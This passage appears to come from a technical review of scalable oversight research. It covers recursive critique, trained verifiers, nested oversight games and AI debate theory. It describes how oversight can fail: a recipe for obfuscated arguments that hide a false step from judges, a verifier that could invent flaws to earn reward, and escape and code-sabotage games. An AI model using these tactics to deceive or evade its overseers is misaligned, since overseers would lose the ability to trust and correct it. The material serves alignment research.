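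Raters also agreed with each other less when the input summaries were less coherent, so poor work at lower levels made the training signal at higher levels noisier. Training on the whole tree was no better than training on only the first group of passages and the summary that combined them, and the last large model trained on the whole tree was worse than the one before it. The researchers had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug. Their models had also drifted under optimisation into habits such as opening summaries with "[X] reflects", so they began each round from a model trained on human examples instead of from the best optimised one. This precaution was more successful, and Wolf and colleagues' results later supported it.

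The experiment included only part of the selection problem. Each step earned its own reward, and no reward passed between levels. So a model that summarised passages gained nothing from misleading the person who rated the next level, though it might have if its reward had depended on the final verdict.

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had people check every step of an argument. The arguments were for claims about film reviews, and each was a tree of claims, subclaims and quotations, at most two levels deep. A participant saw a single step, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true given the subclaims or quotations offered for it. The method distinguished some valid arguments from invalid ones, because participants noticed implausible steps in the arguments for false claims.

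A participant who judges an upper step takes the subclaims as given, much as Wu and colleagues' raters took the summaries as given. But another participant checks those subclaims against the quotations, so a false subclaim can be rejected at its own step even if it misleads nobody higher up. The experiment involved no machine learning, so it can't show whether the participants' judgments would have been reliable if a model had been trained to win their approval.

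### Checking the checkers

A person can judge a critique of a piece of work, or a critique of that critique, instead of returning to the work itself. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, proposed that each step is easier than the last. They first tested this with 32 graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered a question, others read two answers and gave a verdict, and others read two of those verdicts along with the answers. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. A third round of critique, which the researchers tried on two of the sets, reached 94%.

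Each later verdict also builds on more work, so Wen and colleagues compared it with majority votes that took about the same effort. The advantage almost disappeared in this comparison. A critique of critiques beat a majority vote among ordinary critiques by 4 percentage points in mathematics (fewer than three questions out of 64), by less than 3 points in figure reasoning, and by about 1 point or less in the other three sets.

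The researchers then had people judge the work of Qwen2.5 models on questions where the models did better than the people. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the human verdict was more accurate than the AI output being judged, but adding more levels did not reliably help. The figures below are the accuracy of the human verdicts.

| Questions and model | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
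| Mathematics, 7B | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

In three of the four settings, the third round was less accurate than the second, but only by a few questions. The researchers had removed every question that a model always got right or always got wrong. That is reasonable for testing whether critique can separate good answers from bad, but it excludes the questions on which all of a model's answers share the same mistake.

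Models acting as critics almost never corrected mistakes when both answers they read were wrong. On questions that it got right in some attempts but fewer than seven in ten, Qwen2.5-14B gave the correct verdict 98.4% of the time after reading two correct answers, 55.5% after one correct and one wrong, and 1.1% after two wrong. Two more rounds barely changed the 1.1% figure. If two independent answers were each wrong 30% of the time, a critic with these rates would be wrong 28% of the time, compared with 30% for choosing one of the answers at random. Gemma2-9B corrected 13.6% of the cases with two wrong answers in the first round, but only 2.7% in the third. Both are small models from 2024 with no special training as critics.

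Training an evaluator to criticize can lead it to invent flaws. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to read mathematical proofs, list their flaws and give a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Because its reward depended on how close the score was to an expert's, the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score, invent the flaws it listed, and still earn full reward.

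To prevent this, experts graded some of the verifier's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to grade them in the same way. The verifier's reward was now the product of its accuracy and the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed just as accurate. But these grades came from the meta-verifier, so an analysis that exploited one of its weaknesses would also have counted as an improvement.

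A meta-verifier that checks reported flaws can expose an invented flaw but not a missed one. At first the experts' scores penalised missed flaws. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the experts:

1. The verifier produces several independent analyses of a new proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier gives several judgments, and the majority decides whether the flaw is real.
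3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported flaw survives, the proof counts as correct. Unclear cases go to an expert or out of the data.

Repeating the analysis helps if the verifier sometimes notices the flaw. If each independent analysis has a 5% chance of finding it, 64 analyses will all miss it only 3.8% of the time. But if the verifier never recognises the flaw, more analyses don't help, and the proof is then used in training as an example of correct work.

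The results suggest that this did not happen often. Shao and colleagues found that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments. Experts who marked the final system's proofs gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition and full marks on five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the system's own checks, and the system could usually identify what was wrong with its other proofs. The two layers of trained evaluators therefore remained useful while a third model trained against them.

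Li and colleagues compare this training to debate, since one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid, and experts supplied the first grades for both the verifier and the meta-verifier. Many tasks lack these advantages. When the question is whether the evidence shows that a new AI system is safe, for example, experts may disagree about the grades from the start.

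### How many levels of oversight to use

Adding levels of oversight creates more places to fail, but it also lets each overseer supervise a system only slightly stronger than itself. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* models this trade-off as a series of games. In each game, an overseer tries to catch a stronger system that is trying to evade it. If the overseer wins, the stronger system counts as trustworthy and oversees the next one. Oversight succeeds only if every overseer wins its game.

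The chance of winning a game follows the Elo formula from chess, 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)), where G is the overseer's skill at the game and H its opponent's. Let D be the total gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, divided into n equal steps. Let A be the advantage in skill that an overseer has over an opponent of equal general ability. If skill rises one point for each point of general ability on both sides, the chance of winning all n games is

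(1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))⁻ⁿ.

For a total gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Overseer's advantage A | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 0.03% |
| 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 30.6% |
| 800 | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 88.2% |

One step is best when there is no advantage, because each intermediate step adds more risk than it removes by making the games easier. When the advantage is large, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points. Adding steps beyond the best number always lowers the chance of success, because even an overseer facing its equal sometimes loses.

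The researchers had language models play four games to estimate skill and how it grows with ability, then calculated the best chance of success for a 400-point gap. This was 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden malicious behaviour in code and 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape its developer. Debate reached 51.7%, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

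These percentages are extrapolations from single games. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* acknowledges that real steps may depend on each other in ways that increase or reduce errors. The model also allows only two outcomes at each step, a trustworthy overseer or complete failure, but the assistant that leaves out timing flaws is reliable on everything else and would probably pass. The opponents were also told to deceive the overseer but had not trained against it. An opponent that had trained against it could learn which flaws the overseer misses, and its chance of getting past would then depend on how long it had trained as well as on its general ability.

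## Debate along a single path of the argument tree

In the login review, the debate between Alice and Bob ended at a single line of code, and the judge never examined the other leaves of the argument tree. Irving and colleagues hoped that one such path would be enough in a tree of any size.

At each step, Alice lists subclaims that would together establish her claim, and Bob picks one he considers false for her to split next. Whoever is right about the leaf they reach wins the debate. Suppose the aggregator is "all must be true", which Li and colleagues call a classic debate strategy. If Alice's claim is false, at least one of her subclaims must be false, so Bob can always pick a false one. If her claim is true and she splits it honestly, every path ends at a leaf where she is right. In a tree of width q and depth d, the judge therefore answers one question instead of qᵈ.

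*Writeup*, a report on debate research at OpenAI by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, gives a small example. Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, although there are eight. She says that five of them are no greater than 10 and four are larger. Bob knows that the only primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so he disputes the first count. Alice then says that three of the five are no greater than 5 and two are from 6 to 10, and Bob disputes the second count. The judge can now check the few numbers in that range. In the version Irving and colleagues describe, the halving continues until Alice has to say that a particular number, such as 9, is prime.

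At each step the judge also checks that Alice's two counts add up to the count she is defending. Even for the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits, the judge needs only about 100 additions and one primality test.

Following a single path exposes the flaw only if Alice has to stay on it. In informal debates between people about physics questions, Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. The researchers therefore required each round to address one disputed claim from the previous round. Dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguity. In the prime-counting example, "between 5 and 10" might include 5. If it does, the range contains two primes, as Alice says, but she has counted 5 twice. Without a fixed definition, she can choose whichever meaning suits the subclaim that Bob attacks. To prevent this, the researchers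 let Bob question a copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate, which they called cross-examination. The copy has to define the range without knowing which subclaim Bob will attack.

### What optimal debate can decide

Irving and colleagues measured the power of debate by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without help, the judge can decide only questions it can solve within that limit. If one AI may present evidence, the judge can decide any question for which a "yes" has a proof short enough to check. Each further statement by the two AIs adds another "there is" or "for every" to the questions the judge can decide, as each level does in recursive reward modeling.

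If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. It also includes the prime-counting problem, because a computer can go through exponentially many numbers while storing only the current number and the count so far.

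The proof is short because a textbook theorem does most of the work. Every problem in PSPACE is equivalent to asking whether a formula of the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(question, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

is true, where H is a test that takes polynomial time. Alice chooses the values marked "there is" (∃), Bob chooses those marked "for every" (∀), and the judge computes H. If the formula is true, Alice can answer anything Bob does and win. If it is false, Bob can. Li and colleagues trace the idea to work by Chandra and others in 1981, long before anyone applied it to AI oversight. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends the result to NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions.

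The argument treats the judge as a black box, which matters if the judge is a person. A single AI can also prove any PSPACE result to a polynomial-time judge, but the classic method requires rewriting the judge's test as algebra. *How to Avoid Debate* points out that earlier single-AI methods do not work when the computation relies on an outside source such as human judgment. (The paper develops new ones that do.)

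Irving and colleagues call the PSPACE result an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve every problem in the class. They take it to show that, in theory, a weak judge need not limit what people can train AI systems to do.

They also found that their simple protocol can't handle simulations whose steps involve chance. To check a long simulation, Alice states the result after all the steps and after half of them, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. This works if each step has only one correct result. With random steps, Alice can choose outcomes that are each plausible but together make the final result extremely unlikely. For example, she could report that 100 fair coins all landed heads. Each report is believable by itself, so checking any one leaf wouldn't reveal that she cheated.

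### An adversary chooses the leaf

The PSPACE theorem assumes a judge who makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues' example of choosing a holiday shows the strength of following one path, and its weakness when the judge can err. Alice names a destination, Bob names another, and the judge picks one. If the judge compares pairs correctly, Alice can be sure of winning only by naming the best place, because otherwise Bob can name a better one. An amplification tree that compared 1,000 places two at a time would need 999 comparisons over ten levels, whereas the debate needs one comparison. But if the judge wrongly prefers even one of the other 999 places to the best, Bob can name that place and win.

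Suppose a claim holds only if every leaf of its argument tree is true, and let εᵢ be the chance that the judge is wrong about leaf i. Suppose also that all the leaves are in fact true. If the judge answers every leaf, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most the sum of the εᵢ. If the judge answers one leaf picked at random, the chance is the average of the εᵢ. If a dishonest debater knows the judge's weaknesses, the chance is the largest εᵢ among the leaves the debater can steer the debate to.

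Suppose two judges each have an average error rate of 0.1% per leaf on a tree of 1,000 leaves. One errs at random, and the other always misjudges the same leaf and is right about the rest. The table gives the chance of a wrong verdict, assuming that combining never fails and that both debaters know the tree and the judge.

| Work under review | Judge's errors | Judge answers all leaves | Judge answers one random leaf | Debate |
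|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.1% on every leaf | 63% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Sound | One leaf always misjudged | 100% | 0.1% | 100% |
| One flaw | 0.1% on every leaf | 0.04% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| One flaw, on the misjudged leaf | One leaf always misjudged | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Debate handles random errors very well. It avoids the false alarms that accumulate over 1,000 leaves, and it still finds a single flaw, which a random check almost always misses. Redundancy also takes fewer judgments, since asking three judges about the final question takes three, compared with 3,000 for the whole tree. But debate handles the systematic error no better than checking everything does. Testing the second judge on 100 random leaves would reveal the problem less than 10% of the time, and only if the overseer knew the right answers.

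If the tree is fixed, misjudged leaves are more dangerous to an honest Alice than to an honest Bob. A dishonest Bob needs only one true leaf that the judge rejects, whereas a dishonest Alice needs the judge to accept every false leaf, because Bob can attack any of them. But Alice chooses how to split her claim. An honest Alice can look for an argument that avoids questions the judge gets wrong, and a dishonest Alice can look for one whose only false step is such a question. Suppose she has 5,000 possible arguments, each with one false step at a different leaf, and the judge wrongly accepts a random 0.1% of such steps. The chance that the judge would accept the false step in at least one argument is then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A debater who can search through many trees can therefore make the judge's errors as harmful as if they added up over the leaves of one tree.

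Irving and colleagues' first experiment shows how debate can reduce a judge's errors and also concentrate the ones that remain. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and trained a small neural network as the judge. It learned to recognise a digit from six random non-black pixels and was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players saw the whole image. One named the true digit, the other named a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels from the image until the judge had seen six. The players were search programs that could test moves against the judge.

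The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to work. Requiring the liar to name a digit in advance helped the judge considerably. Without that requirement, the liar won whenever the judge guessed wrong, and the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4%.

According to OpenAI, the judge's mistakes on random pixels had no obvious pattern, but most successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the rules let players reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest player couldn't disprove an 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white. The liar's search found this weakness, which the judge's average error did not reveal.

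*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out an argument that a system trained by debate would be safe, therefore has to assume that human input is reliable enough on the questions that debates bring to the judge. To improve reliability, Irving and colleagues suggest using majority votes, giving more weight to better judges, training judges, and identifying the kinds of question that people cannot judge confidently. The last of these would help with systematic errors, but only if someone can recognise those questions.

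### How much the judge has to read

A debate that ends at one leaf can still leave the judge with a long transcript to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines debate query complexity. For a yes-or-no problem, this is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and transcript together, to reach the right verdict every time. The transcript can be much longer, because only the bits the judge reads count.

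The first method represents the problem as a circuit, a network of simple components called gates that each compute "and" or "or" from two inputs. The debate follows a single path through the circuit, starting at the final gate and moving down one level at a time. The debaters take turns pointing to the input that supports their side. The judge reads the route and the one input bit where it ends, which is at most one bit more than the number of levels in the circuit. An "all must be true" tree with 1,000 leaves needs ten levels of two-input gates, so the judge reads at most 11 bits.

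For deep circuits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a different method, which they also call cross-examination:

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob either accepts her values or points to a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's value for that gate and the gate's two inputs, and checks that one step.

If Alice's final value is wrong, Bob can look for the earliest gate with a wrong value. Its inputs are correct, so Alice's value can't follow from them. If all her values are right, no such gate exists. Bob can also win by showing that her value for the final gate contradicts the answer she is defending.

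Naming one gate among s takes log₂ s bits, and the check takes three more, which gives the bound

debate query complexity ≤ log₂(size) + 3.

For a circuit with a million gates, that is about 23 bits. If the circuit is 1,000 levels deep, the first method could require 1,001 bits. To make this reduction possible, Alice has to write out a million values.

The main theorem extends this from circuits to everything that polynomial-length debate can decide. The original judge's verdict on a debate is itself a polynomial-time computation, so Alice can write out that computation and Bob can point to a mistake in it. If the computation needs a circuit with nᶜ gates for a question of n bits, the new judge reads about c·log₂ n + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems with debate query complexity O(log n), meaning at most a constant times log n, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This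 class is PSPACE with the addition of a polynomial-size table that may depend on the question's length but not on its content.

The converse holds because a judge who reads so few bits can only ever look at polynomially many places in the transcript. The debaters can leave out rounds the judge would never look at, and a polynomial-size table can describe everything the judge might do.

No method can do much better. If a judge reads k bits, choosing each based on those already read, the verdict can depend on at most 2ᵏ different bits across all possible questions. So if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n of them. Allowing the judge to choose bits at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

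Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a question of a million bits needs at least around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. The upper bound depends on how complex the judging is. If the original judge's computation takes n³ gates, where n is the question's length in bits, the circuit has 10¹⁸ gates and the upper bound is about 63 queries, which is still remarkably few.

With fewer queries, the judge also has fewer chances to make random errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume a judge who reads every bit correctly, so the estimates below are an inference from their result. If each of k answers is wrong with probability at most ε, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most kε, even if the errors depend on one another. With ε = 0.1%, the bound is 2.3% for 23 answers and 6.3% for 63. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one answer, which raises the bound by only 0.1 percentage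 points. To keep the bound at 1%, a judge who gives 23 answers can be wrong about one time in 2,300, while a judge who checks a million leaves can be wrong only one time in 100 million.

Much of the reading is also mechanical. A program could read Bob's pointer, so a person would give at most three answers and the bound would fall to 0.3% for a circuit of any size. As in any debate, however, ε must be the error rate on the questions the debaters choose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries a debate needs when some of them call for human value judgments.

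### Debaters with unlimited computing power

All these results depend on Bob finding the flaw whenever there is one. Irving and colleagues assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, as does the work on query complexity. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, explains that nobody expected real debaters to have such power. The hope was that trained models would represent problems in clever ways that let them find the right path without going through an exponentially long argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, calls the assumption of unlimited computing power too strong, and later protocols, beginning with doubly-efficient debate, relax it for narrower classes of problems.

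Prime counting shows how much computation the assumption can require. To choose the half with the wrong count, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains. For the primes up to 2ⁿ, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. That is about 10¹⁵ steps for n = 100, which a large computer can manage. For n = 200 it is about 10³⁰, which would take 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps per second. The judge would still have to check only about 200 additions and one number, but if Bob could not do the calculation, he would have to guess which half's count was wrong.

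## Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest Alice can put Bob in this position on purpose. If she splits a false claim into parts that neither debater can check, Bob knows that at least one part is false but has to guess which. Repeating this at every level produces an obfuscated argument, in which a false conclusion rests on many plausible steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the flaw. Irving and colleagues recognised in 2018 that winning a debate might take more computation than real debaters have. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that people debating in ordinary language could often create this situation, with arguments that were hard to tell apart from honest ones.

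### Debates about physics

The debaters in these experiments knew a fair amount of physics, but the judges did not. One question was about what happens to the water level when icebergs with different things inside them melt, and others were about a circular train track and a ball on a string. Judges had to get full marks on a short critical reasoning test and miss at least one easy physics problem, so they could follow an argument but probably couldn't answer the questions themselves.

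By then the debate rules dealt with evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but Barnes and Christiano thought a dishonest debater could still construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. In their published examples, it was unclear at each early split which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except to look at every step.

A judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones are long too. The honest argument trees that the researchers published already had around 30 nodes when less than half filled in. In one about icebergs, only one branch had reached a leaf after more than 20 nodes. At the leaves, the two sides barely disagreed. The largest gap was on a claim to which the honest debater gave a probability of nearly 100% and the opponent gave 96%. But if a conclusion depends on 17 such claims all being true, and each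 has an independent 96% chance, the conclusion has only about a 50% chance.

Such small gaps are hard to judge. The debaters are scored on the probabilities they state. With a logarithmic score, for example, an honest debater who says 99.9% beats an opponent who says 96% only if the judge considers the claim more than 98.9% likely. Barnes and Christiano found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side at a leaf, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

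This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how often obfuscation works. At the stage Barnes and colleagues describe, the research group did most of its testing internally. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had written several of these arguments, reviewed them and judged that a practised debater could produce them in general, but had not robustly shown this by experiment. Nobody had systematically given the arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws. In 2025, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes said that the honest debaters may have used poor tactics and might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

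### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would support your answer if people accepted it, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
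4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Defend each of these two claims in the same way.

After many repetitions, either the debater is defending something true or they can assume many false claims, from which almost any conclusion follows.

Propositional logic gives an exact version. Suppose Alice has to defend a claim F that both debaters know is false. She picks a statement A that seems 50% likely to be true, then claims both A and A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"). An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is false exactly when A is true. One of Alice's claims is therefore false, but Bob can't tell which unless he knows whether A is true.

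Alice now splits both claims again, using two more statements, B and C, that are each 50% likely. She defends A with

- leaf 1: B ⇒ A
- leaf 2: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

and she defends A ⇒ F with

- leaf 3: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- leaf 4: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F).

If A is true, leaves 1 and 2 are true because an "if … then" statement with a true conclusion is always true. But A ⇒ F is then false, so leaf 3 is false if C is true, and leaf 4 is false if C is false. If A is false, leaves 3 and 4 are true and the flaw is in one of the first two. There are four cases:

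| A | B | C | The only false leaf | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | Leaf 1 | 25% |
| False | False | Either | Leaf 2 | 25% |
| True | Either | True | Leaf 3 | 25% |
| True | Either | False | Leaf 4 | 25% |

Alice uses B ⇒ A instead of B because B might be false even when A is true, which would give Bob a second flaw to find. Her way, a true claim splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. After d levels, a false claim has 2ᵈ leaves, exactly one of which is false, so the chance that any given leaf is the false one is 1/2ᵈ. With ten levels there are 1,024 leaves, and each is 99.9% likely to be true.

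In a debate on this tree, Bob doesn't know where the flaw is, so he has to guess at each split. His chance of reaching the false leaf is 1 in 1,024, the same as if he checked one leaf at random. A judge who never makes a mistake would therefore give the wrong verdict 99.9% of the time.

Giving Bob more ways to express himself doesn't solve this. The researchers' rules let him say that A is 50% likely and that A ⇒ F is certainly false if A is true. He can then state exactly why the argument fails, but the judge still doesn't know which claim to examine. The rules also deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next branch. An honest debater expects to recover those points on reaching the flaw, but Bob would usually lose points at all ten levels and find nothing. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* accordingly describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater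 to force a draw. Barnes told Filan that a forced draw is as worrying as a dishonest win, since the method is useless if every debate ends in a draw.

### Why a sound argument looks the same

Now suppose Alice has a sound argument of 1,000 steps and Bob is the dishonest one. He says it contains a mistake that he can't find. This sounds reasonable because, as in the earlier tree of 1,000 leaves, if each step independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, there is a 63% chance of at least one mistake. Alice replies that the chance of error in each step is lower than 0.1%.

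The judge hears the same exchange whether the argument is sound or obfuscated. One debater says that mistakes are rare enough to trust the conclusion, and the other says that there is probably a mistake somewhere. Examining a single step doesn't help much, because every step in a sound argument is correct, and so are 999 of the 1,000 steps in an obfuscated argument with one flaw. The judge would need to check 950 of those steps at random to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw.

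If the judge decides for Alice unless Bob identifies a mistake, obfuscated arguments win. If the judge instead decides against Alice whenever Bob says that there is a mistake he can't locate, no long argument can win, even a correct one. The first rule fails soundness, which means that an honest opponent can beat a false answer. The second fails completeness, which means that an honest debater can win with a true answer. Barnes pointed out in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that soundness is easy to get by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty is keeping completeness as well.

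Barnes and Christiano conclude that people may be able to trust only arguments in which a random search would find the flaws. An argument qualifies if it is short enough to search thoroughly, or if its conclusion is correct unless many of its steps are wrong. For example, if at least 10% of the steps must be wrong for the conclusion to be false, then 29 random checks of an argument with a false conclusion have at least a 95% chance of finding a wrong step, whether the argument has 1,000 steps or a million.

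*How to Avoid Debate* calls a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the human answers never changes the result. (Here ε is a share of all the answers, not the chance of an error at one leaf.) A person can verify such a computation with the help of a single AI. In one version, which assumes that a cheating AI is limited to polynomial time, the number of human answers needed is proportional to 1/ε, however many the full computation uses. Without robustness or some other special structure, no method of this kind works for every computation, because the result may depend on every answer being right. The paper suggests making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer, though this won't correct mistakes that people share.

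### A number with hidden factors

Factoring is a simple example of the problem. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding the two primes is extremely hard. In Barnes and Christiano's example, the dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors because there are none below some value X and none above it, with X chosen so that both claims seem equally plausible.

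Alice can use as many ranges as she likes. A number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she only has to cover the candidates up to that point. If she divides them into 1,000 ranges and claims that each contains no factor, exactly one claim is false. Bob can run the quick test and know that Alice is wrong, but to identify the false claim he would have to narrow down where the factor is. With enough levels, he would have to factor the number.

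Bob can argue in turn that the number failed the primality test, and give a proof that the test is reliable. Alice then answers that the proof must contain a mistake, although she can't say where. Their positions now look almost symmetrical.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would work, because the two arguments look so different. Bob could probably convince the judge that finding an error in his proof is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. Alice's failure to find an error would then be good evidence that there isn't one, but Bob's failure to find the factor would not be evidence about whether it exists. A judge could also learn to reject arguments of Alice's type. The researchers worried that arguments on other subjects may not differ so clearly. They note that people have believed some incorrect mathematical proofs for years.

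Barnes gave Filan an example from physics. In a dispute about mechanics, she might find an argument suspicious because the problem would usually be easier to solve in terms of energy. In quantum physics, she would have no idea which ways of arguing are reasonable. An expert may well feel that an argument is odd, but this helps only if the expert can explain why to a judge who doesn't know the subject.

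### Amplification has the same problem

A reply in the discussion of Barnes and Christiano's post describes amplification's counterpart to an obfuscated argument as a decomposition containing questions the model can't answer. Such a decomposition can arise without anyone intending to mislead.

Suppose someone asks whether RSA-2048 is prime, and the person doing the amplification divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges. Each copy of the model gets one range and gives the most likely answer, "no factor here". The copies are right 99.9% of the time. The person combines their answers correctly and concludes that the number is prime, which is wrong every time. Having exactly one wrong leaf in every review is the worst pattern of errors for an "all must be true" tree.

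Voting on each range doesn't help, because every copy makes the same reasonable guess. Distillation makes matters worse by training the model to give the amplified system's wrong answer to the original question, which the model might otherwise have answered correctly with the quick test.

If copies are allowed to say they don't know, the system can avoid the false conclusion. But they may be slightly unsure about the steps of a long, sound argument too. According to the reply, telling a tree that uses an obfuscated split from one that uses a good split sometimes requires unpacking the whole tree, which amplification is supposed to make unnecessary.

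### What debaters with limited computation can establish

The earlier result that optimal debate can decide every problem in PSPACE relied on debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions about problems in a smaller class called MA, short for Merlin and Arthur. For a problem in MA, Merlin can support a correct "yes" with a proof of polynomial length that Arthur can check in polynomial time. Arthur may toss coins while checking, so a small chance of error remains.

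Debaters can establish only what they could have written out in full. A system able to write a million steps could defend an argument tree of width 10 and depth 6. The original hope was that debaters could also defend trees of depth 100, with 10¹⁰⁰ leaves, by expanding only the part in dispute. Barnes and Christiano still expected debate to verify arguments too long for an unaided person to check. But such arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used in training, and the researchers believed many important decisions have no argument that is small or robust enough.

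The restriction had already caused problems in the human debates. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident of an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. The expert's reasoning is short because it relies on concepts the expert trusts from experience. A version for a layperson must avoid or justify these concepts, so it is longer and has a different structure. The expert may then be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in it.

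### Writing out the whole argument

One way to prevent obfuscation is to stay within this limit and have the debaters write everything down. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that each debater begin with a complete argument, from which the opponent could quote unsupported or contradictory passages. The reply was that this works, and is close to how one might run debate in practice, but does not handle problems outside MA.

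*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) develops the theory of doubly efficient debates, in which the honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself and the judge needs far less. The task is a fixed set of instructions, which may include questions for a person. When people's answers are consistent, the debate works like cross-examination on a circuit. Alice writes down every step, including her predictions of people's answers, and Bob disputes one. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

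Obfuscation fails because Bob can carry out the same instructions himself. If the task has T steps, he does about T steps of work, compares his record with Alice's and points to the first difference. That step is a mistake, since all the earlier steps agree. Alice can't leave out steps that would take an enormous computation to fill in, because her record has to contain every step.

The theorem doesn't require the debaters to be equally capable. An honest debater can always win using computation at most proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant as T grows.

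The protocol also covers plans that Alice has to invent. She first writes down a plan and a justification, known in the theory as a witness, and then records a step-by-step check of both. The guarantee holds if a person with enough time could have verified the plan from this record. The theorem assumes that Alice is given the witness, so it doesn't show that finding a good plan is feasible.

Barnes and Christiano point out that a model trained to imitate human checkers could also check a complete written argument. But that model would have to judge every step, which would bring back the false alarms that debate avoids.

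Splitting a computation in half does not by itself cause obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version that repeatedly halves the computation, as in the earlier check of a long simulation, so that the judge doesn't have to handle the full record. This works because Bob can run either half and see which is wrong, whereas he has no such way to find the error in an obfuscated argument.

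### When people's answers vary

People don't always answer a question the same way, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human answers as random. Alice must now state the probability of a "yes" at each step. If she could then choose the answers herself, she could cheat as in the earlier example of 100 coins all landing heads.

To prevent this, independent copies of Alice and Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 for each random choice. The debaters add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If either copy picks honestly, the result is uniformly random. The answer is "yes" if the result is no larger than the probability Alice stated.

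Bob can stop the debate at any step and dispute the probability Alice gives. The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study's method. If Bob disagrees, the judge puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

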